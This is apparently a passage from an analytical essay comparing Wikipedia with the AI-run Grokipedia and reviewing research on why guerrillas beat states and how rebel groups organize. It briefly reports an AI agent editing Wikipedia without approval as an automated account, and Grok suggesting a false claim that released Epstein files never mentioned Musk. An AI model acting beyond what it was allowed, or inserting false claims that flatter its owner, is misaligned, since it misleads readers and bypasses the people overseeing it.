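### Failed encyclopedias, lost newcomers and entrenched administrators

*Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2013) compared eight early online encyclopedia projects, using archives and interviews with their founders. Besides Wikipedia, they included Nupedia, Interpedia, Everything2 and h2g2. Interpedia's members discussed plans and technology in the 1990s without producing an encyclopedia. Everything2 and h2g2 attracted many writers, but all seven of the other projects stayed far smaller than Wikipedia.

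Hill argued that four things set Wikipedia apart. Its founders offered a familiar product, since people knew what an encyclopedia article should look like, whereas Everything2 and h2g2 asked for something new. They concentrated on the text and took their software from elsewhere. Contributing was easy. Articles displayed no author's name, so people felt free to change what others had written. These explanations are plausible, but with eight projects and one success, nobody can tell which of the four mattered, or how much was luck. Smaller attempts may also have left no record, so one in eight can't be treated as a success rate.

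The number of people who made at least five edits a month to the English Wikipedia peaked at more than 50,000 in 2007 and fell to about 30,000 over the following years. To explain the decline, Halfaker, Geiger, Morgan and Riedl (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, rated samples of newcomers and found that the proportion who meant well had hardly changed since 2006. But established editors rejected more and more of the newcomers' work, often with tools that show recent edits one after another and can undo any of them with a single click. Newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay. The community had also made its rules harder to change, so later arrivals had less say in them.

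Quick repair can therefore do harm that the formula leaves out. Wrongly undoing an honest edit takes an editor a second, but it may drive away someone who would have contributed to Wikipedia for years. Some of the decline probably had other causes, such as volunteers having already written the easy articles.

Control can also become more concentrated as a project grows. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that a few leaders end up controlling even democratic organizations, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this on 683 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, many of them about games or television series. As a wiki grew, its members became less likely to appoint new administrators, who have the power to block users and delete pages. The existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about the project's own rules, and they undid more of experienced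 contributors' work. Some of this may only be because larger wikis need more policing, but the findings contradict the idea that open editing keeps a project democratic.

In one severe case, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for most of the 2010s, blocked people who disagreed, and slanted articles on history toward Croatian nationalism. Outsiders complained publicly in 2013, but other editors did not remove the group's leader until late 2020. In the formula, W stayed large because of the administrators, who normally keep it small.

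Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that even on the English Wikipedia, 0.1% of editors had written nearly half of the text that readers saw. Those editors can't order anyone to write, though, and dissenters can leave and take a copy of the text, as some Spanish editors did in 2002 because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Wikipedia passes the test of dispersed control better than Linux does, although enforcing the rules is much more concentrated than writing the articles.

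### AI-written text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors can repair bad edits with little effort only if they can recognize them quickly. An AI model can write a fluent article with invented references in seconds, but an editor may need an hour to look the references up. Maintainers of open-source software also now face contributions that take longer to check than to produce.

Suppose volunteers can check 400 suspicious articles a day and 500 arrive. The backlog grows by 100 a day, to 36,500 after a year, and the average survival time grows with it. L no longer settles. Real volunteers would presumably start skipping checks or quit before then.

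Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated that more than 5% of the new English articles from August 2024 contained a large amount of AI-written text. More recently, the share that volunteers flagged fell from about 20% to 15 or 16%, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). These figures are rough because detection tools miss some AI-written text and flag some human writing.

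English Wikipedia's editors responded by making removal quick again. In August 2025 they adopted a rule that lets administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it was clearly written by AI and nobody reviewed it. An administrator who finds a reference to a book that does not exist no longer has to check the other references. In March 2026 the editors prohibited using language models to "generate or rewrite article content", as ARY News' *Wikipedia bans editors from using AI to generate article content* (2026) quotes the rule. Until then, they had only advised against using the models to write new articles from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, or use one to help translate articles from languages they know well enough to check the result.

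The German Wikipedia had adopted a ban in February, by 208 votes to 108, and applied it to discussion pages as well, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. Opponents argued that nobody could enforce such a rule without reliable detection. To address this, the English rule requires more than a suspicious writing style before anyone punishes an editor, according to IBTimes Singapore's *No AI Writing Allowed*. That protects honest editors with a bland style, but also anyone who carefully hides their use of AI.

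In an early case, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, set up an AI agent named Tom, which opened a Wikipedia account in late February and worked on articles about AI safety and other subjects. When editors asked, the agent readily disclosed what it was. They blocked it indefinitely, partly because nobody had approved it as an automated account, and it then published complaints on its blog, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent* (2026).

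The English ban passed by 40 votes to 2. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). So 42 people settled a major rule for all of them, although anyone could have joined the discussion.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk had accused of left-wing bias for years. This is the closest thing so far to a direct contest between Wikipedia and an AI-staffed organization. Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and had more than 5 million within a few months. Volunteers took almost 15 years to write the first 5 million articles of the English Wikipedia.

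xAI's language model, Grok, produces Grokipedia's articles, but much of the text comes from Wikipedia. A few days after the launch, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. A little over half of the launch articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares nearly all the launch articles with Wikipedia's and reports that many were highly similar and some passages were identical. Articles on politicians and controversial topics were less similar, which suggests that xAI focused its rewriting on them.

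Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion, which typically took about three minutes in the first months. Grok also suggests changes itself. By February 2026 its own suggestions made up more than three-quarters of the total, and it accepted about two-thirds of them, compared with 70% of those from humans, according to CJR. A model that reviews its own work may miss the same errors it made when writing. The day after the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him.

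Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggestion in the following three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, first sold shares to the public on 12 June, but weeks later its Grokipedia article still did not mention the sale, although several readers had pointed out the omission. Grok had earlier approved about three-quarters of factual corrections. At that rate, it would have approved nearly 10,000 of the 13,002 suggestions that were waiting.

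When ClueBot NG broke down, people did its work more slowly. Nobody outside xAI could do the same when Grokipedia's updates froze, because only xAI can change the articles. Even the most active human contributor, who had submitted more than 8,000 corrections, could only wait. After Grok rewrote much of the site in March, the log of past decisions listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, even though some of those changes were still in the articles. Updates resumed in September, after five months, and xAI released a redesigned version 0.3 at the end of that month.

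### Accuracy, sources and slant

When PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, looked at passages in which Grokipedia differed from Wikipedia, it found that the new text lacked references, cited sources that did not support it, or made misleading or opinionated claims. A year later, PolitiFact's founder described similar problems in articles about himself, one of which confused his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). He also thought that Wikipedia could learn from Grok's ability to find obscure details. Neither PolitiFact nor Adair gives an error rate to compare with Nature's four errors per article, so it is unclear how much less accurate Grokipedia is overall.

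The evidence on sources is more systematic. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and had more citations, but that many of these pointed to sites Wikipedia's editors regard as unreliable. Some articles cited conversations with Grok itself, and dozens cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. The researchers got a similar result with outside ratings, which matters because judging sources by Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia. The review of earlier research in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) says later studies also found worse sourcing, especially on political and controversial subjects.

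Individual articles on Wikipedia and Grokipedia can differ sharply in slant. Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025) reported that Wikipedia's article on George Floyd opened with his murder by a police officer and the protests that followed, while Grokipedia's emphasized his criminal record and the damage from riots. The average difference is smaller. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* summarizes earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing on both sites, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

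*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in the biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's biography reads as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seems on both sites, but the effect is about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Its biographies of the most liberal politicians therefore read further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative read further right.

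Posztos concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates differences rather than favouring a party. But the point where the two sites agree seems to be near the typical Democrat, not halfway between the parties, so Grokipedia's biographies would still be further right on average than Wikipedia's, which fits the earlier research. All these studies compare the two encyclopedias only with each other, so we can't tell from them which is closer to neutral.

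### Readers, and why the contest is an imperfect test

DiResta and Robertson give several measures of how much people and AI systems use Grokipedia, including an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Wikipedia gets billions of visits a month, several hundred times as many.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English articles | over 7 million | over 6 million |
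| Who can change an article | almost anyone | Grok, sometimes at a reader's suggestion |
| Rank among websites | top ten | 11,022nd (June 2026) |
| Citations in AI systems' answers (March 2026) | about 25 million | about 356,000 |

Grokipedia's counter shows 83 million views for its article on Barack Obama, but the whole site gets only 6.7 million visits a month, so automated programs probably account for most of those views. Google and several chatbots began to show Grokipedia less often in early 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026). The site's traffic fell sharply again between August and September.

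So far Wikipedia is easily beating Grokipedia, but this is weak evidence that a dispersed group can beat an AI-staffed organization. Readers were already used to Wikipedia, and 25 years of links help it in search results, so Grokipedia might have few readers even if its articles were better. Grokipedia was also a side project for a company that mainly sells other things. Its five-month freeze shows the danger of relying on a single owner, but a more committed owner could have kept it running. And Musk wanted an encyclopedia with a different outlook, which is a different goal from writing the most accurate one.

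The comparison also has a bias that favors Grokipedia, which started from text that Wikipedia's volunteers had spent two decades writing and checking. Anyone may copy that text for free. A fair test of an AI-staffed encyclopedia would have Grok write from original sources, with no access to Wikipedia even in its training data. If Wikipedia's volunteers stopped contributing, Grokipedia would lose much of its best material for new articles.

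The result may also soon be out of date. Most of the comparisons describe articles from the first months, before the March 2026 rewrite, although Posztos looked at both sites again that November. Newer models make up fewer facts. Wales acknowledged this in June 2026 but still called the problem "very, very bad" and would not let AI edit Wikipedia directly, as Kitson reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026).

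AI systems that answer questions directly, often with information from Wikipedia, are a greater threat to it because people no longer need to visit the site. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. The Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms that human readership is declining, particularly because fewer people arrive from search engines, but does not estimate by how much. Many automated visitors now imitate people. The Foundation improved its methods for detecting them in March 2025 and June 2026, which lowered the count of human views. It can't apply the newest method to data more than 90 days old because it deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy.

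Wikipedia is funded by donations, not advertising, so losing visitors does not directly threaten its income. But people usually become editors or donors after reading Wikipedia, and someone who sees a Wikipedia error repeated in a chatbot's answer may never visit the page where they could fix it. If visits keep falling, errors will probably last longer, first on obscure pages that few people watch.

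## Guerrilla wars: how often the weaker side wins, and why

Unlike Wikipedia's editors, guerrillas risk their lives. They fight in small, mobile groups because they would lose an open battle against a state's army. If they often beat states, they are the best evidence that dispersed people can hold out against a unified organization that is trying to destroy them. Several researchers have counted how often guerrillas win, and their answers differ widely.

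### How often states win

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, listed 197 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers, against 19 million and 256,000 in North Vietnam, which gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 after halving. Because both numbers grow with the size of a country, the threshold is lower than it sounds, and a state with a little over three times its opponent's population and armed forces meets it.

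The stronger side won 88% of the wars that began in 1800–1849 but only 49% of those that began in 1950–1998, counting stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the stronger side. The wars listed in the study's appendix give nearly the same result, 28 of 32 and 21 of 44. These figures include conventional wars as well as guerrilla wars, among them the Korean War, the Gulf War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel counts as the weaker side in the Six-Day War because the Arab states together were larger, but it won with a highly unified army.

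*Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It includes only guerrilla wars, in which the rebels use hit-and-run attacks, avoid direct battle where possible, and seek the support of at least part of the population. The incumbent wins if it destroys the rebel organization or makes no political concessions. An incumbent that concedes all or nearly all of the rebels' demands, as the United States did in Vietnam, loses even if its army won most of the battles. Anything in between is a draw, such as the deal in which Colombia's M-19 guerrillas disarmed and became a political party.

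Great Powers won 81% of their guerrilla wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states' success rate fell similarly, from 80% to 33%. Draws count as failures here too, so rebels did not necessarily win the other 60% of the later wars against Great Powers.

*Paths to Victory* (2013), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Department of Defense, examined 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. It set aside one war without a clear result and 11 wars over colonial rule or apartheid, which its researchers thought wider historical changes had decided. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59 wars (47%), including mixed outcomes in which they came out ahead. If all 11 colonial and apartheid wars counted as government losses, that share would fall to 40%.

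Governments did much better in the civil wars covered by Balcells and Kalyvas (2014). *Does Warfare Matter?* examined 147 civil wars from 1944 to 2004. When rebels fought as guerrillas, governments won 66% of the wars, rebels won 11%, and 22% ended in draws. The paper used Lyall and Wilson's coding of outcomes with some changes, so most of the difference probably comes from which wars it included. A sample of civil wars probably includes fewer foreign occupiers, who lose unusually often.

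| Researchers | Wars counted | Share won by the state or stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Arreguín-Toft | 197 wars between unequal opponents | 88% in 1800–1849, 49% in 1950–1998 |
| Lyall and Wilson | 286 guerrilla wars | Great Powers: 81% before the First World War, 40% after; other states: 80% and 33% |
| RAND | 59 insurgencies, 1944–2010 | 47% |
| Balcells and Kalyvas | Guerrilla wars among 147 civil wars, 1944–2004 | 66% |

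States clearly used to win more often. How often they win now depends heavily on which wars researchers include and how they count draws.

### Unequal stakes

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that the stronger side often loses because it has less at stake. Rebels fighting a foreign power may lose their country, while the foreign power can go home. As the war drags on, voters, or rival members of the elite in a dictatorship, grow tired of it and make the government withdraw, even though its army may still be undefeated.

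Suppose victory is worth 20 to a state and 100 to the rebels, in units that combine lives and money. Each year of war, the state loses 5 and the rebels lose 10. If each side quits once its losses equal the value of winning, the state lasts 20/5 = 4 years and the rebels last 100/10 = 10. The rebels win although they lose twice as much every year. To make the rebels quit first, the state would have to raise their losses above 100/4 = 25 a year, which it can't do unless it can find them.

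A state that foresaw ten years of war would never start this one, because it would lose 50 to gain something worth 20. Past losses are also no reason to quit in the fourth year if victory looks close. Mack's argument therefore works best when a state expects to win quickly and its public then learns that it won't. Arreguín-Toft thinks strong states are especially likely to make this mistake. American planners in Vietnam searched for the number of casualties at which North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South. By 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded that inflicting that many would be virtual genocide.

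The evidence for Mack's argument is mixed. Lyall and Wilson found that foreign occupiers did much worse than other incumbents after 1918, as he would expect, but not before. However, a government fighting rebels at home can have as much at stake as the rebels do, since its leaders may face exile or death if they lose. States outside the Great Powers won even less often than the Great Powers after 1918, and many of them were in this position, so unequal stakes can't explain those defeats.

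Mack also argued that the difference in stakes follows from the difference in power. If he was right, strong states should have kept losing at about the same rate as long as they were equally dominant, but they have lost more and more often. His argument can explain that rise only with an added claim, for example that the spread of nationalism made independence worth more to the rebels. Arreguín-Toft adds that powerful states often convince themselves that they have a lot at stake. Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 partly because it thought control of the Cape protected the sea route to India, and India was central to its empire.

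### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the weaker side succeeds when the two sides fight in different ways. Direct strategies target the enemy's armed forces. Indirect strategies target the enemy's will to continue, and for the weaker side this usually means guerrilla war. The stronger side's indirect strategy is what he calls barbarism, which includes systematic violence against civilians and bombing campaigns that kill them to no military purpose. He expects the following winners:

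| | Weaker side fights openly | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side attacks armed forces | Stronger | Weaker |
| Stronger side uses barbarism | Weaker | Stronger |

An army built to destroy other armies makes slow progress against people who avoid battle, and the delay gives the public at home time to turn against the war. When the two sides' strategies match, the stronger side can use its advantage. In his data, the stronger side won 76% of wars with matching strategies, which lasted 2.7 years on average. It won 37% of wars with mismatched strategies, which lasted 4.9 years on average.

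Mismatched strategies explain little of the stronger side's long decline, however. They occurred in about 6% of wars in 1800–1849 and 22% in 1950–1998. The stronger side failed 63% of the time when strategies differed and 24% when they matched. If those two rates had stayed constant, the growing number of mismatches would have raised the stronger side's overall failure rate by about (0.22 − 0.06) × (63 − 24) ≈ 6 percentage points, but it actually rose by 39 points, from 12% to 51%.

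Most of the change happened in wars that his appendix lists as having matching strategies. The stronger side failed in 2 of 30 such wars in the first period and 12 of 30 in the last. Those 12 include Algeria's war of independence, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Vietnam, although he says elsewhere that he coded Vietnam as a mismatch. Long wars are hard to label with a single strategy for each side. In Vietnam, the United States bombed the North, fought regular units, hunted guerrillas and assassinated their leaders.

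The claim that barbarism defeats guerrillas is also doubtful. Russia ended an almost thirty-year war in the Caucasus by cutting down the Chechen forests that hid its opponents and then shelling their mountain strongholds. But in RAND's study, 23 of the 33 governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment lost, compared with eight of the other 26. This doesn't prove that brutality backfires, because some governments may have turned to it when they were already losing. Arreguín-Toft himself thinks barbarism works only as a military strategy. France used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, and the resulting outrage helped it lose Algeria.

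### Armies that lose touch with civilians

Lyall and Wilson blame the way modern armies get their supplies. Until the First World War, soldiers bought, requisitioned or looted most of their food and fodder near the fighting. They were often brutal, but they dealt with local people every day and learned who held power and who hated whom. A mechanized army needs fuel and spare parts from home, and many of its soldiers operate and maintain vehicles. The rest mostly live on large bases and drive through villages without stopping. They can't tell rebels from bystanders, so they punish the wrong people, some of whom then join the rebels for protection.

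To test this, they calculated the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's army before the war. Among wars since 1918, going from the least mechanized quarter of armies to the most mechanized quarter lowered a state's expected chance of winning by about half, with a margin of error from 7% to 89%. The more mechanized armies also did worse than others in the same decade, which general trends since 1918, such as the end of empires and the arrival of television, could not explain.

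Since 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while those that used 25 or fewer won 41 of 103. The helicopters may not have caused the defeats, because states probably send them to the wars they find hardest.

Two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–2004 show how the loss of information might work. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers and mostly patrolled without getting out. The 101st had one vehicle, usually unarmoured, for every 68 soldiers. It sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot, and its soldiers gave Iraqis the number of an anonymous telephone line. Tips from Iraqis rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week the following January. The 101st arrested an average of 11 people a day, while the 4th arrested 33 and detained many innocent people. The 101st faced about five attacks a day, and the 4th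 faced more than any other American division.

The 4th had the harder area in one respect, because it included Tikrit, which was near Saddam Hussein's birthplace and home to many of his generals. Wilson was also close to the events, having served as a division's chief of plans in Iraq. The town of Sharqat allows a closer comparison, because a river split it between the two divisions. As lawlessness grew on the side that the 4th occasionally drove through, the mayor asked the 101st to take over the whole town. But the 101st's closeness to civilians was dangerous. It lost 84 soldiers, while the 4th lost 34.

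### The contest over tips

In a guerrilla war, civilians have the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, such as which neighbour hides weapons. This knowledge doesn't automatically favour the dispersed side, because civilians can pass it to the army. Whether they do depends on their sympathies, the risk that the rebels will find out and take revenge, and the chance that the army will protect them.

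Suppose n neighbours know about a rebel cell, each independently reports it in a given month with probability p, and the army needs only one report to find it. The cell's chance of getting through the month is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 neighbours and a 1% probability each, that chance is about 60%. If an anonymous telephone line raises the probability to 5%, the cell's chance drops to 8%, even though most of the neighbours still say nothing.

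Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell as mobile phone coverage expanded after the fall of Saddam Hussein. Insurgents could use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but civilians could also use them to report insurgents without going near a soldier. They combined data on the phone network from 2004 to 2009 with records of attacks, and looked at both whole districts and the areas that individual towers covered.

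This fits the idea that rebels depend most on civilians' silence. But the army could also listen to insurgents' calls and trace their phones, which would reduce violence even if no civilian called in a tip. Phones don't always favour the state. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) found that organized violence in Africa was more likely in areas with mobile coverage. One possible reason is that in much of rural Africa no soldiers are close enough to act on a tip, while rebels can use phones anywhere there is a signal.

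### Foreign help and sanctuary

A simpler alternative to each of these explanations is that rebels win when another state arms them or lets them hide across its border. In Lyall and Wilson's data since 1918, a state's expected chance of winning fell by 87% if the rebels had both kinds of help, and by 50% if its army was among the most mechanized. For wars since 1945, the figures are 68% and 61%. These estimates are rough, because the margin of error for the 87% extends to 119%, and a probability can't fall by more than 100%.

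RAND's researchers similarly found that every government that won had substantially reduced the rebels' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence or safe havens. Only two governments did this and still lost. Cutting these supplies mattered more than winning popular support. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut supplies but the rebels kept their popular support, and lost all three in which most people supported the government but the supplies kept coming. Part of this is nearly true by definition, since a government that is winning will usually be capturing weapons and overrunning bases. The researchers also knew who had won when they judged each case, which may have influenced their judgments.

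Foreign help doesn't replace the other explanations. Lyall and Wilson still found an effect of mechanization when they accounted for such help. Arreguín-Toft found that even without outside support, weaker sides were three times as likely to succeed when the two sides' strategies differed as when they matched. But when a rich ally supplies the rebels, their success depends at least partly on resources. According to Balcells and Kalyvas, the two superpowers armed many rebel groups during the Cold War that would otherwise have been too weak to fight, and many of these groups could not continue their wars when the aid stopped.

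### Rebellions that nobody counts

These datasets usually include a rebellion only after about 1,000 people have died, so they omit groups that the police break up in the first month. Janet Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), reconstructed the history of rebel groups in Uganda, including very small ones. Most of the 16 or so that formed after 1986 collapsed before they became a serious threat. New groups were poor, secretive and easy to destroy, and they needed the villagers who first heard about them not to tell the government.

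Suppose 100 groups take up arms and governments crush 75 of them before 1,000 people have died. If governments then win 10 of the other 25 wars, researchers who count only wars with at least 1,000 deaths will report that governments win 40% of the time, although 85 of the 100 groups failed. These numbers are invented, except for the 40%, which is the rate Lyall and Wilson found for Great Powers after the First World War. For someone deciding whether to join a new group, the relevant figure is the 15% of all groups that governments did not defeat.

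Missing cases probably don't explain why states won so much more often in the nineteenth century. Lyall and Wilson admit that they have too few early cases, particularly of rebels whom the state wiped out. Adding those would raise the states' nineteenth-century win rate and make its later decline steeper.

Missing cases could still distort the recent figures. If modern police forces catch most weak groups early, the groups that get as far as a war will be mostly strong ones. States could then be winning a smaller share of recorded wars even though they have become better at preventing rebellions.

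### Whether the winners were dispersed

The four counts record how rebels fought or how large they were, not who gave the orders, and a group can fight in small bands under strict central command. Lyall and Wilson count the Chinese civil war of 1945–1949 as an insurgent victory, but Mao's Communists had a central leadership and ended the war with a huge regular army. In Vietnam, the Americans fought a state as well as guerrillas. The win rates therefore can't show that dispersed groups beat unified ones, because many of the winners were unified organizations.

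Balcells and Kalyvas come closest to a direct comparison. They compare guerrilla wars with conventional civil wars, which have front lines and heavy weapons, and find that rebels had their best chance of victory in conventional wars. The rebels who could fight that way were stronger to begin with, so this doesn't mean guerrillas should fight openly. Guerrilla wars lasted 113 months on average, against 40 for conventional ones. Balcells and Kalyvas conclude that guerrilla warfare makes a rebellion easier to start and sustain, but not more likely to win.

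In Mack's terms, scattering and hiding keep the rebels' yearly losses down, so they can fight longer. That helps only if the state runs out of patience first. In the earlier example, the rebels could last ten years and the state only four, because the state's losses were 5 a year. If the state could fight the same war with losses of 1 a year, it would last twenty years and the rebels would lose.

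## How successful rebel movements are organized

Whether a rebel movement was dispersed depends on who set its strategy, raised its money, chose local targets and punished disobedience. The Vietnamese communists, the Afghan mujahideen of the 1980s and the Taliban each outlasted a superpower's army, but they divided these jobs differently.

| | Vietnamese communists | Afghan mujahideen | Taliban after 2001 |
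|---|---|---|---|
| Set strategy | Party leaders in Hanoi | Nobody for the whole movement | A leadership council, based mostly in Pakistan |
| Raised money | The party, through taxes and from China and the Soviet Union | Party leaders from foreign sponsors, commanders locally | Leaders and local commanders |
| Chose local targets | Local committees, within plans from above | Field commanders | Local commanders, within general rules |
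| Punished disobedience | The party | Each commander in his own band | The leaders, though unevenly |

The Vietnamese communists had a strict hierarchy. Orders went from Hanoi through committees for each region, province, district and village, and members met in small cells to criticize one another's conduct. This hierarchy allowed the party to launch the Tet Offensive of January 1968, when its forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities at almost the same time. The North's regular army, with tanks and artillery, won the war in 1975.

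Nobody could have given the mujahideen such an order. Their seven main parties were based in Peshawar, Pakistan, and received weapons paid for mostly by the United States and Saudi Arabia. Party leaders gave the weapons to field commanders inside Afghanistan in return for their allegiance. In *Armed groups' organizational structure and their strategic options*, Sinno (2011) compares someone in the commanders' position to a contractor, and a member of a centralized group to an employee. A commander who disliked his party's policy could take his men to another party or operate without one.

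The Taliban let local commanders plan attacks and raise much of their own money, but the leaders appointed provincial governors, issued a code of conduct and could dismiss commanders. The leaders' control was evident after February 2020, when they agreed to stop attacking American troops in return for a withdrawal. No American soldier died in combat with the Taliban in the 18 months before the last troops left, even though the war against the Afghan government went on. The mujahideen, by contrast, attacked Soviet troops until the last day they were leaving, according to Sinno, despite Soviet threats to halt the withdrawal and pressure from the mujahideen's own sponsors.

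Of these three winners, then, only the mujahideen were dispersed, and they had rich sponsors and a refuge across the border.

### When it pays to centralize

Sinno argues that the best structure for an armed group depends on whether it has a safe haven, a part of the contested territory where its enemies can't seriously disturb it. He doesn't count land across a border, because the host country may cut off supplies or use the group for its own purposes.

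Without a haven, a centralized group is fragile. Its specialized branches need to exchange messages that an enemy can intercept, and it relies on a few leaders whom an enemy can arrest. The capture of Abimael Guzmán badly weakened the Shining Path in Peru. Rigid hierarchy also hurt the communists in Malaya, because police can more easily work out who holds each position in one fixed structure than in several that keep changing. A movement of bands that live among their neighbours and gather their own information loses less when an enemy destroys one band.

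Once a group has a haven, surviving constant attacks is no longer its main problem. It now has to defeat its rivals elsewhere, which takes planning, discipline and coordinated attacks. Commanders who are content to hold their own valleys give those rivals time to recover. Sinno therefore expects the following chances of survival:

| | With a safe haven | Without a safe haven |
|---|---|---|
| One centralized group | Good | Poor |
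| Decentralized groups, groups held together by patronage, or two to four rival groups | Poor | Good |
| Five or more rival groups | Poor | Poor |

He thinks movements with five or more groups do badly everywhere because each group is in effect a tiny centralized organization that the government can easily destroy.

Events in Afghanistan from 1979 to 2001 mostly went as Sinno would expect. Soviet troops could strike almost anywhere, but the mujahideen's loose structure allowed the rebels to keep fighting. It even prevented their leaders from making peace. A party leader's influence depended on how many commanders supported him, and the commanders wanted to keep the government out of their areas and owed their status to the war. Any leader who compromised would have lost commanders to a party that kept fighting. If all seven party leaders had compromised together, the commanders could have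 formed new parties. So neither the Soviet Union nor the mujahideen's own sponsors could buy peace from the party leaders in Peshawar.

The same looseness hurt them after the Soviet withdrawal in 1989. They held much of the countryside safely but failed to unite and take Kabul. American support declined, and the government in Kabul lasted until 1992, after Moscow had ended its aid. The far more centralized Taliban emerged in 1994 and took over the territory of one commander after another. They captured Kabul in 1996. When American bombing and Afghan ground forces took away their haven in late 2001, their government collapsed within about two months.

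This is a weaker test than it looks, because Sinno developed his theory largely from Afghan history. The mujahideen had seven independent parties, which would put them in the bottom row of his table, among the groups he would expect to do badly. The Taliban after 2001 do not fit his theory well either. They kept a central leadership for twenty years with a refuge in Pakistan, the kind of haven he considers unreliable.

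Sinno also studied 111 organizations in 42 conflicts. Reviewing Sinno's *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond*, Schrodt judged that these data support the theory only weakly, and that common statistical methods reveal little about such varied cases. He also found Sinno's explanation of the Taliban's rise less complete than the rest, but thought Sinno had good evidence that Pakistani or other foreign help did not alone explain it.

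The part of the theory about havens has better support. Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015), in *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)*, collected yearly figures on rebel and government forces from 1975 to 2014. Rebels with secure shelter inside the country were much less likely to be defeated, but they usually also needed a large force to win or gain concessions. Among rebellions that lasted at least a year, longer ones did not end better for the rebels. If a loose structure only helps a movement last longer, it may not make the movement more likely to win.

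A movement without central leadership also finds it hard to accept a good peace offer. Of 41 conflicts in the Americas, the Middle East and North Africa that lasted more than three years, Sinno found only two that ended in a settlement lasting over a decade. In Sudan, the rebel leader Joseph Lagu had to bring the southern fighters under his control before he could make peace with the government in 1972. Sinno thinks such settlements are rare because only centralized groups can keep them, and most centralized groups have no safe haven, so governments expect to defeat them and see little reason to negotiate.

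### Where cohesion comes from

Staniland's *Networks of Rebellion* argues that whether a rebel leader can build a disciplined organization depends on the social ties that existed before the war. Staniland distinguishes ties among leaders from ties between leaders and local communities. Groups with both are "integrated", and groups with neither are "fragmented". A "vanguard" group has close-knit leaders but few local roots, while a "parochial" group has strong local roots but little central control.

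The insurgency in Indian-controlled Kashmir shows why money can't easily replace these ties. *Organizing Insurgency* (Staniland, 2012) found that several groups there received substantial funds and training from Pakistan but differed in discipline. One, the Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front, began among middle-class intellectuals with weak links to the countryside. Another, Hizbul Mujahideen, grew out of Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist movement that was not widely popular but had strong roots in local communities.

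India defeated both the Liberation Front and Hizbul Mujahideen, as Idean Salehyan recounts in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 16*, a discussion of Staniland's book by McAllister, Christia and colleagues (2015). The Liberation Front suffered more from the loss of its leaders, while Hizbul Mujahideen failed after the army cut it off from local communities. Salehyan objected that the book explains how groups are organized but does not test whether cohesive groups win more often. Staniland accepted this, saying he thought it plausible that integrated groups survive longer but had not examined it systematically. He also admitted that the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, who developed from a vanguard into an integrated group, did not change in the way he expected.

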